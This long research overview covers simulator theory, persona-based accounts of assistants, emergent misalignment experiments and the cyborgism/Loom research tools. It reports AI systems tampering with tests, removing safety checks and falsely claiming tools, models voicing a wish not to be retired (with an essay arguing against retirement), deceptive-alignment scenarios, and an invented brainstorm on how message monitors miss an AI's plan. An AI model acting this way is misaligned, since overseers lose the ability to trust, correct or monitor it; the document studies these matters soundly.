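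*You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* (2023) describes a model that wrote reviews of nonexistent films in the voices of famously truthful characters. A faithful simulation of such a character would say that they had never heard of the film. Treating the model as a text predictor gives a better prediction here, because a text that begins as a review usually continues as one.

Lawrence Chan replied to Greenblatt that the word "prediction" obscures the difference between the network and its characters. People who think only of prediction end up asking whether GPT-3 is an agent that wants a low loss. Evan Hubinger preferred "predictor" but thought both camps were describing the same thing. janus later wrote that the essay "mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things" and was meant for people who had not noticed them or had no words for them. That seems fair. Distinguishing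 simulator from simulacrum prevents the common mistake of confusing the network with its characters, although the physics analogy can cause other confusion.

The vocabulary has nevertheless remained in use. *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning* (Petillo, Herrington and colleagues, 2025) is the last in a series of posts on what it means to think of a language model as a tool, an agent or a simulator, including where in a network each way of working might appear.

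### Is anything being simulated inside?

*LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* said that nobody seemed to have disagreed with janus in nearly two years. A reply listed four people who had: Barnes, Greenblatt, Oliver Habryka and Alex Turner. Habryka thought janus's core thesis was wrong, and Turner, of shard theory, thought that talk of simulation often gives "a false sense of understanding".

Habryka took a simulation to be a calculation that follows a process forward step by step, and he did not believe that networks predict text this way. Suppose a web page shows a scrambled code followed by the password that produced it. The author started with the password and easily computed the code from it. A model that reads the page in order has to work out the password from the code, which is practically impossible, and imitating the author's thoughts would not help. Habryka added that human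 actors do a lot of thinking that their characters don't, such as when they read up on the period. He had also met people who inferred from the theory that a model could never outdo the humans it imitates, even on tasks where models already had, though janus had denied that a model's ability is limited to that of the best writer in its data.

Defenders answered that the theory is about the text and makes almost no claim about the calculation behind each word. One of them compared language models to GraphCast, a Google DeepMind system that forecasts the weather from past patterns without computing the physics of each parcel of air. Habryka then wondered what the theory ruled out, since AlphaZero, the game-playing system, also looks ahead move by move and so might count as a simulator too. The answer was that a base model has learned to continue whatever it is given, but AlphaZero has learned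 to win, so it would not go on playing like Magnus Carlsen if given the first 20 moves of one of his games.

Greenblatt raised a more technical doubt. Physical laws are interesting because they let us predict the next state from the present one alone. In text, the "state" is the whole text so far. Any process has this property if its state includes its entire history, so the comparison with physics explains less than it appears to.

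Simmons's paper defines the weaker reading exactly. An observer has a model of some system, a set of prompts that stand for it, and a rule for interpreting the replies. The language model simulates the system for that observer if the interpreted replies have the probabilities that the observer's model implies, to within a chosen error. For a fair coin, the prompts might be "flip a coin" and "toss a coin", and a network that gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49 comes close. But if the sampling rule always picks the likelier word, the same network always answers "Heads", so the test applies to the network and the sampling rule together. Researchers can use this definition to check whether a language model simulates a particular system. The check is harder to apply to a person than to a coin, because few observers have an exact model of a person to compare with.

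### Could the simulator have aims of its own?

janus's safety claims apply to a network that really is a predictor. Training only ensures that it predicts well on the training data, and a system with another goal might do that too. One forum writer answered Alexander with a case of deceptive alignment, in which the network contains a schemer who wants paperclips and predicts accurately only until people depend on the model. Calling the network a simulator does not remove this worry.

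Greenblatt showed how little the training loss constrains what a model does when it generates text. In the example, a good language model is altered so that at every step it gives a probability of 1 per cent to a special symbol that never occurs in real text. This raises its average loss by only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, but a text of 1,000 words or word fragments written by the model will contain the symbol with a probability of 99.996 per cent. After the symbol, the model can do anything without increasing its training loss, because the symbol never appears in the training text.

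A model might also recognise its own writing without any special symbol. Suppose each training document starts with a scrambled code for the random passage that follows. Checking a code against a passage is easy, but producing a code that will match a passage not yet written is very hard. If the two don't match, the model can tell it is reading generated text, and its behaviour from then on has no effect on its training loss. Greenblatt noted that this doesn't apply to a perfect predictor, because its texts would be indistinguishable from real ones. Real models are imperfect, and in 2023 their longer texts often repeated themselves in ways no human would write.

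Barnes suggested how a goal might arise without any schemer. A capable model could learn to treat a text as the output of a language model that is trying to predict accurately, and then reason about what such a system would write. If this reasoning improved its predictions, training would strengthen it, and the simulated agent could gradually become part of how the network works. She called the idea speculative and did not know whether the improvement would be large enough to matter.

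She also corrected the simpler belief that the network computes only what it needs to predict the next word. Its calculations at one word can prepare information for use many words later, because training rewards accuracy over the whole passage. One commenter argued that this is less worrying than it sounds. The network may divide its computation between present and future words, but shifting its probabilities to make later words easier to predict would raise its loss on the present word and would not change the later words, which are fixed during training.

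The main reason janus gives for thinking that a base model has no goals applies only while the model is trained on text it did not write. When developers then train the model by rewarding its own replies, what it writes does affect its later score.

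## Does the simulator account fit models trained as assistants?

A base model can write any character, but the systems most people use in 2026 nearly always write the same one, a helpful assistant. Developers achieve this through post-training, in which they train a base model on examples of good replies and then reward replies that people, other models or automatic checks rate highly. They also reward the model for finishing long tasks, such as repairing a program. A post-trained model may still be a predictor whose predictions have narrowed to one character, or the rewards may have produced an agent with aims that no character in its training text had.

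### An assistant made from a script

A developer can turn a base model into an assistant without any post-training. A program puts a description of a friendly, knowledgeable assistant and a few lines of sample dialogue before the user's first message, and the model continues the script. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argued that such a system plays a role, and that any wish or fear it expresses belongs to the role. The paper cites janus for the word "simulacra" and for the idea that a model maintains many possible characters at once. It appeared in *Nature*, with a lead author from DeepMind and Imperial College London, so janus's vocabulary reached a wide scientific audience the year after the original essay.

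Shanahan and colleagues' best example is the game of twenty questions. A user asks the model to think of an object and then tries to guess it. At the end, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. A person who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one every time, but the model had only ruled objects out as the game went on. Shanahan and colleagues think it treats its own character the same way. They add that a model could commit to an object by writing it down in notes hidden from the user.

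Generating a reply several times also helps distinguish kinds of falsehood. A model making something up will give a different answer each time. A model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep naming France as champions, as an honest person in 2018 would have. A model playing a liar may also be consistent, but its story should change with the listener. For example, a dishonest car dealer will lie about a car's age only to a buyer who doesn't know it.

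Shanahan and colleagues limited their argument to base models and warned that after fine-tuning the distinction between simulator and simulacrum "may start to break down". They also found it little comfort that a system is only playing a role if it can send email or use a bank account, since the victim of a role-played fraud still loses real money.

### Post-training as evidence

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) asked what post-training does to a predictor. They wanted to use language models safely by having them predict trustworthy people, and took from janus the premise that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal. They called the optimistic answer the RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a post-trained model still predicts text, but as if it had learned one more fact about where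 the text comes from.

There is a mathematical case for this. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. The best possible model under this rule gives a reply x the probability

P(x) = (1/Z) × P₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β),

where P₀ is the original model's probability, r is the reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward supplying the evidence. Suppose a base model is equally likely to answer the letter about sourdough as a cookery columnist or as a humorist, and raters give the columnist's reply a reward of 1 and the humorist's 0. With β = 0.5, the columnist's share rises to 88 per cent. With β = 0.1, it rises to 99.995 per cent.

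Real training only approximates this result. Under the formula, two replies with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other, but post-trained models often produce mostly one kind of high-scoring reply and lose others that are just as good. Hubinger and colleagues also describe two ways a predictor could turn into an agent. First, a network needs some machinery for pursuing goals in order to predict goal-directed people, and training might keep that machinery, discard the rest of the network and use what remains to choose replies directly. They thought that mixing ordinary text prediction into post-training would help against this. Second, training might produce a system that has a simple goal and works out how to get reward, because such a system could be simpler to specify than the right helpful character.

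Even if the hypothesis is true, developers may not get the character they want, because "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" can both explain a high reward.

In *Taming Simulators* (2023), Bereska and Gavves drew the opposite conclusion from the same theory. They accepted janus's account of base models but argued that RLHF creates an agent on top of the simulator. Neither paper included an experiment that could settle the question. Bereska and Gavves worked at the University of Amsterdam with a grant from the European Research Council.

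### Bad code and bad characters

An unexpected result in 2025 provided something to test. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security hole. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also began to say that AI should enslave humans, and suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. On a set of eight unrelated questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

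Three comparisons narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. The third comparison used the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class, and that model did not become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on the intent the training examples imply.

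We would expect this if a model infers from each reply what kind of person would write it. Suppose an honest programmer leaves a security hole in 2 per cent of answers and a saboteur does so in 80 per cent, and the model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the assistant is a saboteur. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds by 40. After two such answers the probability of a saboteur is 62 per cent, and after three it is 98 per cent. If the user requests insecure code, an honest programmer would write it too, so the answers are not evidence about the assistant's character.

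The harm was also diffuse and, in the researchers' words, "non-goal-directed". Announcing that humans should be slaves is typical of a stock villain, but a schemer would have good reason to avoid it.

The misalignment that Betley and colleagues found evidently does not require a well-behaved assistant to invert. This counts against explaining it by the Waluigi effect, in which training for a good trait makes its opposite easier to reach. They also trained a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, that had never been post-trained for good behaviour, and it gave misaligned answers at an even higher rate than the assistant version. The exact rates are uncertain because some answers count as both insecure code and misalignment.

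### Looking for the character inside the network

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a misaligned persona in GPT-4o's activations. They first showed that training a model on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect as training it on bad code. One model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

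They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 2.1 million features, and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful training. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest of the ten is active in ordinary documents on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned copies behave better. The rise in its activity also separated every misaligned model in their main comparison from every aligned one.

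The feature can serve as a warning, because it became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored zero for misalignment. When a model did give misaligned answers, training it on only about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated them.

These results are too varied to describe as a single evil character. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, and different training sets produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, none of which matched the effect of any one feature alone. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar variety in four models with public weights. Training strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned.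 When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. This strongly supports the view that the bad behaviour comes from characters in the text.

Neither Betley and colleagues nor the OpenAI researchers cite janus's essay, so their work was not simply an application of simulator theory. OpenAI's paper does cite activation addition, which Alex Turner's team developed, as a source for its steering method.

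These experiments may also be atypical. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites Minder and colleagues' argument that training on one narrow kind of data is an unrealistic stand-in for full post-training, and that researchers should mix in harmless examples. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared only once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad.

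### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

Anthropic's researchers found directions for character traits without first training a model to misbehave. In their method, persona vectors, a developer describes a trait in plain words and an automatic procedure computes a steering vector for it. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait as well as suppress it, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

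Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, report that the method worked for the traits of evil, sycophancy and making things up. The same vectors respond both to prompts that ask for a trait and to training that instils it. This suggests that training and prompting select characters in a similar way, as the conditioning hypothesis requires.

But a vector may capture only part of a character. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) tested whether steered models would start trying to persuade users without being asked. Models steered towards evil showed the trait, but their tendency to persuade did not change consistently. Fine-tuning on text from an evil persona changed that tendency greatly.

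A second discovery, the assistant axis, bears more directly on ordinary assistants. The axis is a direction in a model's activations, and the assistant sits near one end of it, close to helpful, professional human types. Steering a model toward the other end seems to make it stop identifying as an AI, and emotional conversations can also move it that way. The same axis exists in the base models behind these assistants, where it appears to represent people who resemble an assistant. There would be no reason to expect this if post-training had built the assistant from nothing.

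### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, combined these findings into a general account in February 2026. In their persona selection model, a network learns many characters during pretraining, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They claim no originality and credit janus, the role-play paper and *Conditioning Predictive Models* among their predecessors, so simulator theory had become part of how researchers at a leading laboratory explain their own product.

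Some of the evidence for the simulator account comes from odd behaviour that nobody would train on purpose. Claude has explained why humans crave sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but stories about dangerous AI often mention them.

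The account also has practical implications for developers. If a model must keep its instructions confidential, they should train it to say that it can't reveal them rather than deny having any, because a denial is what a liar would say. They can keep a training example of bad behaviour from worsening the Assistant's character by adding a request for that behaviour to the prompt, a method called inoculation prompting. They can also add better role models to the training text. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the early training data made the assistant behave better, while adding descriptions of malign AI made it behave worse. They see Anthropic's constitution for Claude partly as an attempt to supply such a role model.

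### Is there anything behind the character?

If the persona selection model is complete, anyone who fully understood the Assistant's beliefs and aims would never be surprised by the system's behavior. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether it is complete and compare several possibilities.

In the "operating system" view, the network runs the character and has no preferences itself. In the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster that AI researchers often draw wearing a friendly mask, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves them. The "router" view lies between these two. For example, a model rewarded for keeping users talking might learn to switch to a new character whenever the user seems bored. The system as a whole would then act as if it wanted to hold the user's attention, even though no character did.

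A router could also deceive without any character telling a lie. Suppose a network can play one character who knows about events up to 2025 and another whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the network to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, the router could send those questions to the second character, who can truthfully say it doesn't know.

A test with an imaginary coin shows that post-training changes more than what the Assistant says. The researchers wrote a user's message that offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant probability problem if a coin lands heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it lands tails. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model complete it. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The model's preference for the result that led to the pleasant task persisted across 50 versions of the message, including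 ones where that result was tails. The base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50 per cent.

A pure predictor should treat the coin as fair, because the user is supposed to be reporting what happened. The base model simulates this coin by Simmons's definition of a simulator, but the post-trained model doesn't. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, as in the shoggoth view. A milder explanation is that the Assistant's traits show up in everything the model writes, including other people's lines. Either way, the strict form of the conditioning hypothesis is hard to maintain.

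Other evidence counts against the idea of the shoggoth as a hidden agent with plans. When Claude Opus 4.6 receives a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continues the text as part of a computer file, much as a base model would. A hidden agent could pursue its own goals here, but the model typically shows no sign of a goal outside the conversations it was trained on.

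### What heavy reinforcement learning might add

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any character to copy. Networks that start with random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. It is uncertain whether this also happens in a network that already contains thousands of characters who know how to pursue goals. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse what the network already has, as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. Most assistant training also rewards things that a capable person might do anyway.

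The cited evidence on how much post-training adds is mixed. In one study, language models struggled to learn unfamiliar codes. In another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain new abilities. A comparison of one model before and after post-training found that under 1 per cent of its features were new. That figure may understate the effect of post-training, because features inherited from text may be easier for researchers to recognise, and a small number of new ones could still matter a great deal.

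OpenAI's experiments with reinforcement learning come closest to a direct test. In one, Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, yet the model became broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues infer that it already had some representation of bad behaviour for the reward to strengthen. The model's private reasoning supports this. The original o3-mini's reasoning often included reminders that it was ChatGPT, while that of the retrained versions sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT".

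The other experiment is more realistic and fits the character account less well. During reinforcement learning, a model in the o3-mini family learned to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests, and by the end of training it did so about 80 per cent of the time. It scored zero on the main measure of misalignment, which covers malice and encouragement of crime. But compared with a copy trained with a stricter grader, it more often claimed to have answers that required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its task.

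A defender of the character account can say that this is how a cheat behaves, and a cheat is as familiar a character as a villain. Some evidence supports this. After OpenAI trained GPT-4o on written examples of the same kind of cheating, the researchers found a feature that is active when one character deceives another, and steering with it increased the false claims about tools. However, they did not report the same analysis for the model that discovered cheating through reward rather than from examples, where a goal with no precedent in the text would be most likely to appear.

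Developers greatly scaled up post-training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had the impression that the persona selection model predicted behaviour as well as before. Their impression is useful because they work with these systems every day, but it is not a measurement, and they expect that much more reinforcement learning could weaken the account. The character account is currently best supported for conversation and brief fine-tuning. It is least secure for models that spend most of their post-training on long tasks, where automatic checks reward the result and no reader judges whether the behaviour suits the Assistant.

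## Did cyborgism help people do alignment research?

In *Cyborgism* (2023), Nicholas Kees Dupuis and janus argued that alignment researchers should work with base models, which haven't had the post-training that gives a model a steady character and teaches it to finish tasks. The model would supply the ideas and the person would do all the steering. OpenAI had recently published a plan to hand more and more of its alignment research to language models, with people mainly supervising. Dupuis and janus feared that making models good enough for this would also produce the autonomous agents that alignment research is supposed to guard against.

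"Cyborgism" listed four faults that made GPT-3 a poor research assistant. It did not pursue goals, it became incoherent over long texts, it was poorly grounded in present reality, and its writing was erratic. A company that fixed all four would have built most of what a dangerous agent needs. But the same faults can be useful. A model with no goal will follow any line of thought, and one that forgets can look at a problem afresh when a person is stuck. A model poorly grounded in reality will reason from an absurd premise without objecting.

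A base model's erratic writing helps anyone who keeps only the best of many attempts. If 5 per cent of its continuations contain a striking idea and the rest contain nothing useful, the chance of getting at least one striking idea in 20 continuations is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. An assistant that gives much the same competent answer every time is better for someone who wants one reply, but asking it 20 times adds little.

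### How Loom works

Loom, the program janus built for working this way, grew out of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that offered the only public access to GPT-3 in 2020. janus found that the model's first attempt at a passage was usually far below its best, but each retry took about 15 seconds and the game could not store alternative versions. So janus wrote a program that ran many copies of the game at once and showed up to a dozen continuations side by side. In one of the resulting stories, a character mentioned a "Loom of Time", and a later branch included its operating manual. janus built a real Loom after getting direct access to GPT-3. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) described an interface of this kind for writing branching fiction. Reynolds and McDonell later worked on the role-play paper with Murray Shanahan.

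A session goes like this:

1. The user writes the beginning of a document.
2. The model writes several continuations, each of which becomes a branch.
3. The user reads them, picks one and edits it if necessary.
4. The model continues from there, usually after no more than a paragraph.
5. The user can return to any earlier point and grow a new branch.

The public code, socketteer's *loom*, also lets the user bookmark passages and view the whole tree. *Loom plugin for Obsidian* describes a later version for the note-taking program Obsidian, in which one keystroke produces a new set of branches from the cursor.

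Here is an invented session. A researcher wants to know how a program that monitors an AI's messages might fail. A base model may not answer a direct question, so she starts a report in which the failure has already happened: "The monitor read every message and still missed the plan, because". She gets three continuations:

- **A:** "each message was harmless. Only their order mattered."
- **B:** "it was a Friday, and the canteen had run out of soup."
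- **C:** "it had learned what was normal from the same AI."

She drops B, opens A and adds "We would have caught it if". One of the new continuations is "we had asked who else was reading them". She had assumed there was only one AI, so she bookmarks this. She then goes back to C, which suggests a different weakness. She now has two ideas to investigate, neither of which comes with evidence that real monitors fail like this.

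The user can steer the text considerably without typing, just by choosing among continuations. Choosing one of four supplies 2 bits of information, so 30 choices supply 60 bits, enough to pick out one path among about a billion billion after reading only 120 passages. janus mostly worked this way, generating fewer than five continuations on average but sometimes more than 100. janus's largest tree runs to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch to about 300.

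### Why not use an assistant?

Choosing between continuations steers the text only if they differ in ways that matter. AI assistants' answers often don't differ in this way, a problem called mode collapse. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023) explains how to manage the variety of continuations. Dupuis and two others wrote the guide for AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers.

The main setting is the temperature T, which makes the new probability of each word proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its original probability. If a phrase continues with "tea" 70 per cent of the time and "coffee" 30 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 raises "tea" to 84 per cent, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 60. High temperatures also make thousands of nonsensical words more likely, and users found that anything above 1.5 mostly gave gibberish. The guide recommends 0.5 to just over 1 for a base model, with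 five to ten continuations near the start of a tree and one or two further down. GPT-4's assistant version needed a temperature of 1.2 or 1.3 to produce useful variety.

Dupuis and janus also had a safety reason, since an assistant's preferences influence everything it writes in ways its user cannot see. If a base model has no preferences about where a text goes, only the person's preferences direct it. They gave a genie as an example of what to avoid.

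One reader doubted that anyone could tell whether the person was still in control. Dupuis agreed that this was the critical question and hoped the project would help answer it. This is hard to tell even with a base model. If all four continuations are based on the assumption that a monitor is the right safeguard, choosing among them won't lead the researcher to question it, and she can type the objection herself only if she thinks of it.

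The guide raises a problem that I think is more serious for alignment research, which is that some kinds of work tolerate variation much less than others. Readers will take a strange turn in a story as deliberate. In a scientific paper, a false statement is evidence that the author is careless, so a base model tends to follow it with more false statements. The guide counts technical alignment research among the less tolerant kinds of work, and suggests using a base model to explore and an assistant model to develop the most promising branches. Its team did this with a GPT-3 base model and the assistant version of GPT-4. So within three months of the proposal, people trying it were already giving the more exacting work to the kind of model the proposal had warned against.

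### Objections and answers

Tools that help people think about alignment also help people who want to make AI more powerful. Dupuis and janus called this the weakest part of their case. They argued that alignment research was more verbal and philosophical than capabilities research, and so might gain more from a model that is good with words. They also suggested avoiding public demonstrations, making the tools awkward for outsiders to use, and restricting access if necessary. They admitted that these barriers would probably be least effective if the methods worked well, because more people would then want them.

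Records of successful sessions pose a related danger. Every choice in Loom shows which continuation a skilled person preferred, and a developer could train a model to make the same choices. The better cyborgism worked, the more useful its records would be for building an agent that needed no human. *Cyborgism* warns against using the records this way, but it also proposes training models on such data to bring them closer to their users' thinking, with no safeguard except the researchers' own vigilance.

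Other readers thought the human would be too slow. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the greatest possible speed-up as 1/(1 − p) when a machine instantly does a share p of the work. A machine that does half the work can make it at most twice as fast, and one that does 90 per cent can make it at most ten times as fast. One commenter would have been very surprised by a gain of even 50 per cent, and expected agents to do better. Dupuis and janus had hoped for more than speed. They thought a person working closely with a model might come up with ideas that neither would produce alone. Amdahl's law doesn't rule that out, but the claim needs evidence.

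The evidence that cyborgism helped was thin. *Cyborgism* describes most of it as anecdotal, and neither the proposal nor the guide compares researchers who used Loom with researchers who didn't. janus had used GPT-3 to draft forum posts, question simulated alignment researchers and generate comments on unpublished drafts. It became a running joke that whenever a collaborator suggested an idea, GPT-3 had already suggested it to janus. But janus, who had used GPT-3 intensively for only about six months, wrote that it had "not been massively directly helpful" for alignment research.

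janus claimed larger indirect benefits. Hours of daily practice had shown how these models behave, and simulator theory came out of that experience, although GPT-3 did little to help write the essay. janus had also explained in 2020 why models do better when they reason step by step, about two years before this was widely recognised. If simulator theory counts as a result of cyborgism, it is probably the most influential one, and janus got it by studying the model, without needing the model's ideas about alignment to be any good.

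That kind of practice is hard to pass on and was never likely to spread through a whole field, because it needs months of immersion and a strong temperament. A reader who tried Loom found it fun but often frustrating, and asked for a video of an expert using it. janus supplied one and explained that the public version was old and hard to use, while the newer ones were private. Another user warned of losing sleep and being hurt by what the characters said. janus agreed that only psychologically resilient people should attempt it.

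### From Loom to Pantheon

For a while, the project had funding and recruits. The Long-Term Future Fund paid Dupuis a year's stipend, and newcomers worked on cyborgism at AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS in 2023. The camp team hoped to compile a library of prompts so that newcomers would not have to spend hours finding their own. Besides the proposal and the guide, the *Cyborgism* sequence on the Alignment Forum contains four posts from 2023, including a two-part "Philosophical Cyborg".

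In July 2024 Dupuis and Sofia Vanhanen released a tool that reversed the roles of user and AI. *Pantheon Interface* (2024) describes how the user types a stream of thoughts, as in a diary, and AI characters called daemons interrupt with questions. Each daemon first lists many possible comments and then picks one. The user doesn't have to learn how the model behaves, which addresses the complaint that Loom was hard to use. One early user thought that some of the discarded questions were better than the chosen ones, because the daemons favoured surprising comments over obvious but useful ones. Dupuis and Vanhanen had noticed this too. They had prioritised surprise to stop the daemons from repeating themselves, since mode collapse was still a problem in the new tool.

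They had planned to run the daemons on base models, and wrote prompts that produced interesting characters. But as soon as a real user's notes were added, which looked nothing like the prompt, the characters "would always collapse into chaotic nonsense". The released version used an assistant model for the daemons and kept a base model only to predict the user's next thought. This is the clearest practical test of the preference for base models, and the people who ran it wanted base models to succeed. They also published the code, because they judged the possible harms to be fairly small and no longer thought the secrecy proposed in 2023 was necessary.

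### What the practitioners did next

According to NicholasKees's forum profile, by 2025 Dupuis and Vanhanen had founded Mosaic Labs, where they were building Nexus, a platform that uses AI to help groups discuss and reason together. Like cyborgism, Nexus uses AI to support human judgement, but it is not specifically for alignment research.

janus went the other way and made the models themselves the subject. With Antra Tessera, janus founded Anima Labs in 2025, a non-profit in San Francisco funded by private donors and partner organisations. Its staff observe models in long conversations and group chats, and build tools that keep retired models available. One project published 630 interviews with 14 Claude models about being retired. All the current Claude models expressed a wish to continue, whatever the interviewer's attitude. In *On Deprecations* (2025), Tessera and janus argue that companies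 should avoid retiring models at all. The interviews are good evidence of a stable disposition in what these models say, but a character learned from human writing would probably say it too, so they can't settle whether anything lies behind it.

*A Conversation with Anima Labs* (2026), by an independent researcher of human consciousness, acknowledges that critics accuse this circle of confirmation bias, but argues that without such work nobody would have noticed that Claude 3 Opus had an unusual personality. That may be overstated, but it is close to what janus forecast in the 2023 proposal, which claimed that people with long experience of a model would be the best at spotting odd behaviour. Long, open-ended conversation is a reasonable way to find things worth testing, but they still have to be tested.

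### Choosing paragraphs and choosing projects

*Cyborg periods* (2023), a forum post from the same month as the proposal, predicted that many fields would go through a period when people working with AI outperform both people and AI alone. Chess and Go had already gone through such periods. The post warned that some of these periods might be very short and cited cyborgism as a good example of preparing for them.

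Alignment research seems to have entered such a period, but mostly with AI agents. Developers worked on all four of the faults that Dupuis and janus had wanted to leave alone, and by 2026 leading laboratories were having agents write code, run experiments and carry out other research tasks under human direction. Dupuis and janus had expected agents to remain poor substitutes for researchers until they were nearly powerful enough to threaten humanity. Agents are no longer poor substitutes on many tasks, but people still dispute how close they are to being that powerful.

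People still make choices when they work with AI, but less often. A Loom user made a decision at every paragraph, while a researcher directing an agent decides what to work on, gives it instructions and perhaps some notes, and judges the result. Accepting or rejecting a finished result gives only one bit of information, so much more depends on the instructions and on how well the researcher can check the work. In mathematics a computer can do the checking, which is why David Lorell could post a Lean proof about natural latents without writing the argument out in prose. Most alignment research has no such checker, so the case for having a person follow the reasoning closely is as good there as it was in 2023.

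The reliance on base models for doing research did not last. *The Compleat Cybornaut* had anticipated that companies might release fewer of their best base models, and suggested treating cyborgism as an attitude towards language models that could outlast the use of base models. People who study how models work still value base models, because comparing one with its assistant version shows what post-training has changed.

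## Which of these frameworks could be proved wrong?

Cyborgism came with a claim that an experiment could have refuted, that people working closely with base models would have ideas neither could reach alone. For the theories in this report, it is often harder to say what the experiment would be. A theory can offer definitions, theorems, predictions or a way of looking at things, and each of these fails differently. The weather provides an example of each:

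- **Definition:** "A heatwave is three days in a row above 30 °C." No weather can refute this, but doctors may find it useless if most deaths happen on the second day.
- **Theorem:** "If each day has a one-in-ten chance of being hot, whatever the days before it were like, three given days will all be hot one time in 1,000." The arithmetic is right, but hot days come in runs, so the theorem doesn't apply to real summers.
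- **Prediction:** "Madrid will have a heatwave next July." By August everyone will know.
- **Way of looking:** "The atmosphere is an engine driven by the difference in temperature between the tropics and the poles." No single observation refutes this. It fails if forecasters who think this way do no better than others, and they may take years to notice.

| Framework | Exact definitions | Theorems | Measurements | What would count against it |
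|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | Natural latents, with errors in bits | When one agent's latent is a function of another's | Similarity between networks, but no direct test for natural latents | Networks that predict well but contain no usable version of a known natural latent |
| Selection theorems | Agent, environment and success, separately for each theorem | Successful agents encode a world model or need a memory | World models recovered from agents in a small simulated environment | Capable systems with no internal structure in common |
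| Infra-Bayesianism | Infradistributions, their update rule, regret | How fast an agent can learn the best guarantee | A small program on simple decision problems | Worlds where every hypothesis an agent can afford to compute guarantees too little |
| Shard theory | None agreed | None | The maze network, and the effects of steering | Past rewards that fail to predict which goal a network pursues |
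| Simulator theory | Simulation of one system, for one observer | A few about idealised models | Features for characters, and tests of assistants | A base model with an aim that persists whatever text it continues |

Infra-Bayesianism is the clearest example of an exact theory that observation can hardly disprove. Suppose an agent's hypothesis guarantees an average reward of 0.4 per round, but the average after a million rounds is 0.3. The hypothesis is almost certainly false, but the theorems remain true because they describe what happens if one of the agent's hypotheses is correct. Examining the inside of a language model wouldn't disprove the theory either, since it is about how an agent could reason and makes no claim about how today's networks do. The hope that useful hypotheses will be practical for agents to compute with could still prove wrong, but the 2026 program is too small to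 test this.

Without agreed definitions of "shard" and "simulacrum", a supporter can fit many different results to shard theory and simulator theory, even though both are about real networks and so ought to be easier to refute.

### Looking for natural latents

In 2021 Wentworth planned one kind of experiment for each part of the natural abstraction hypothesis. A detailed simulation of a realistic system would show whether a short summary of one region captures everything about it that is relevant to distant regions. It would also show whether people recognise that summary as one of their own concepts. Finally, someone would train a neural network in a simulated world with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside the network.

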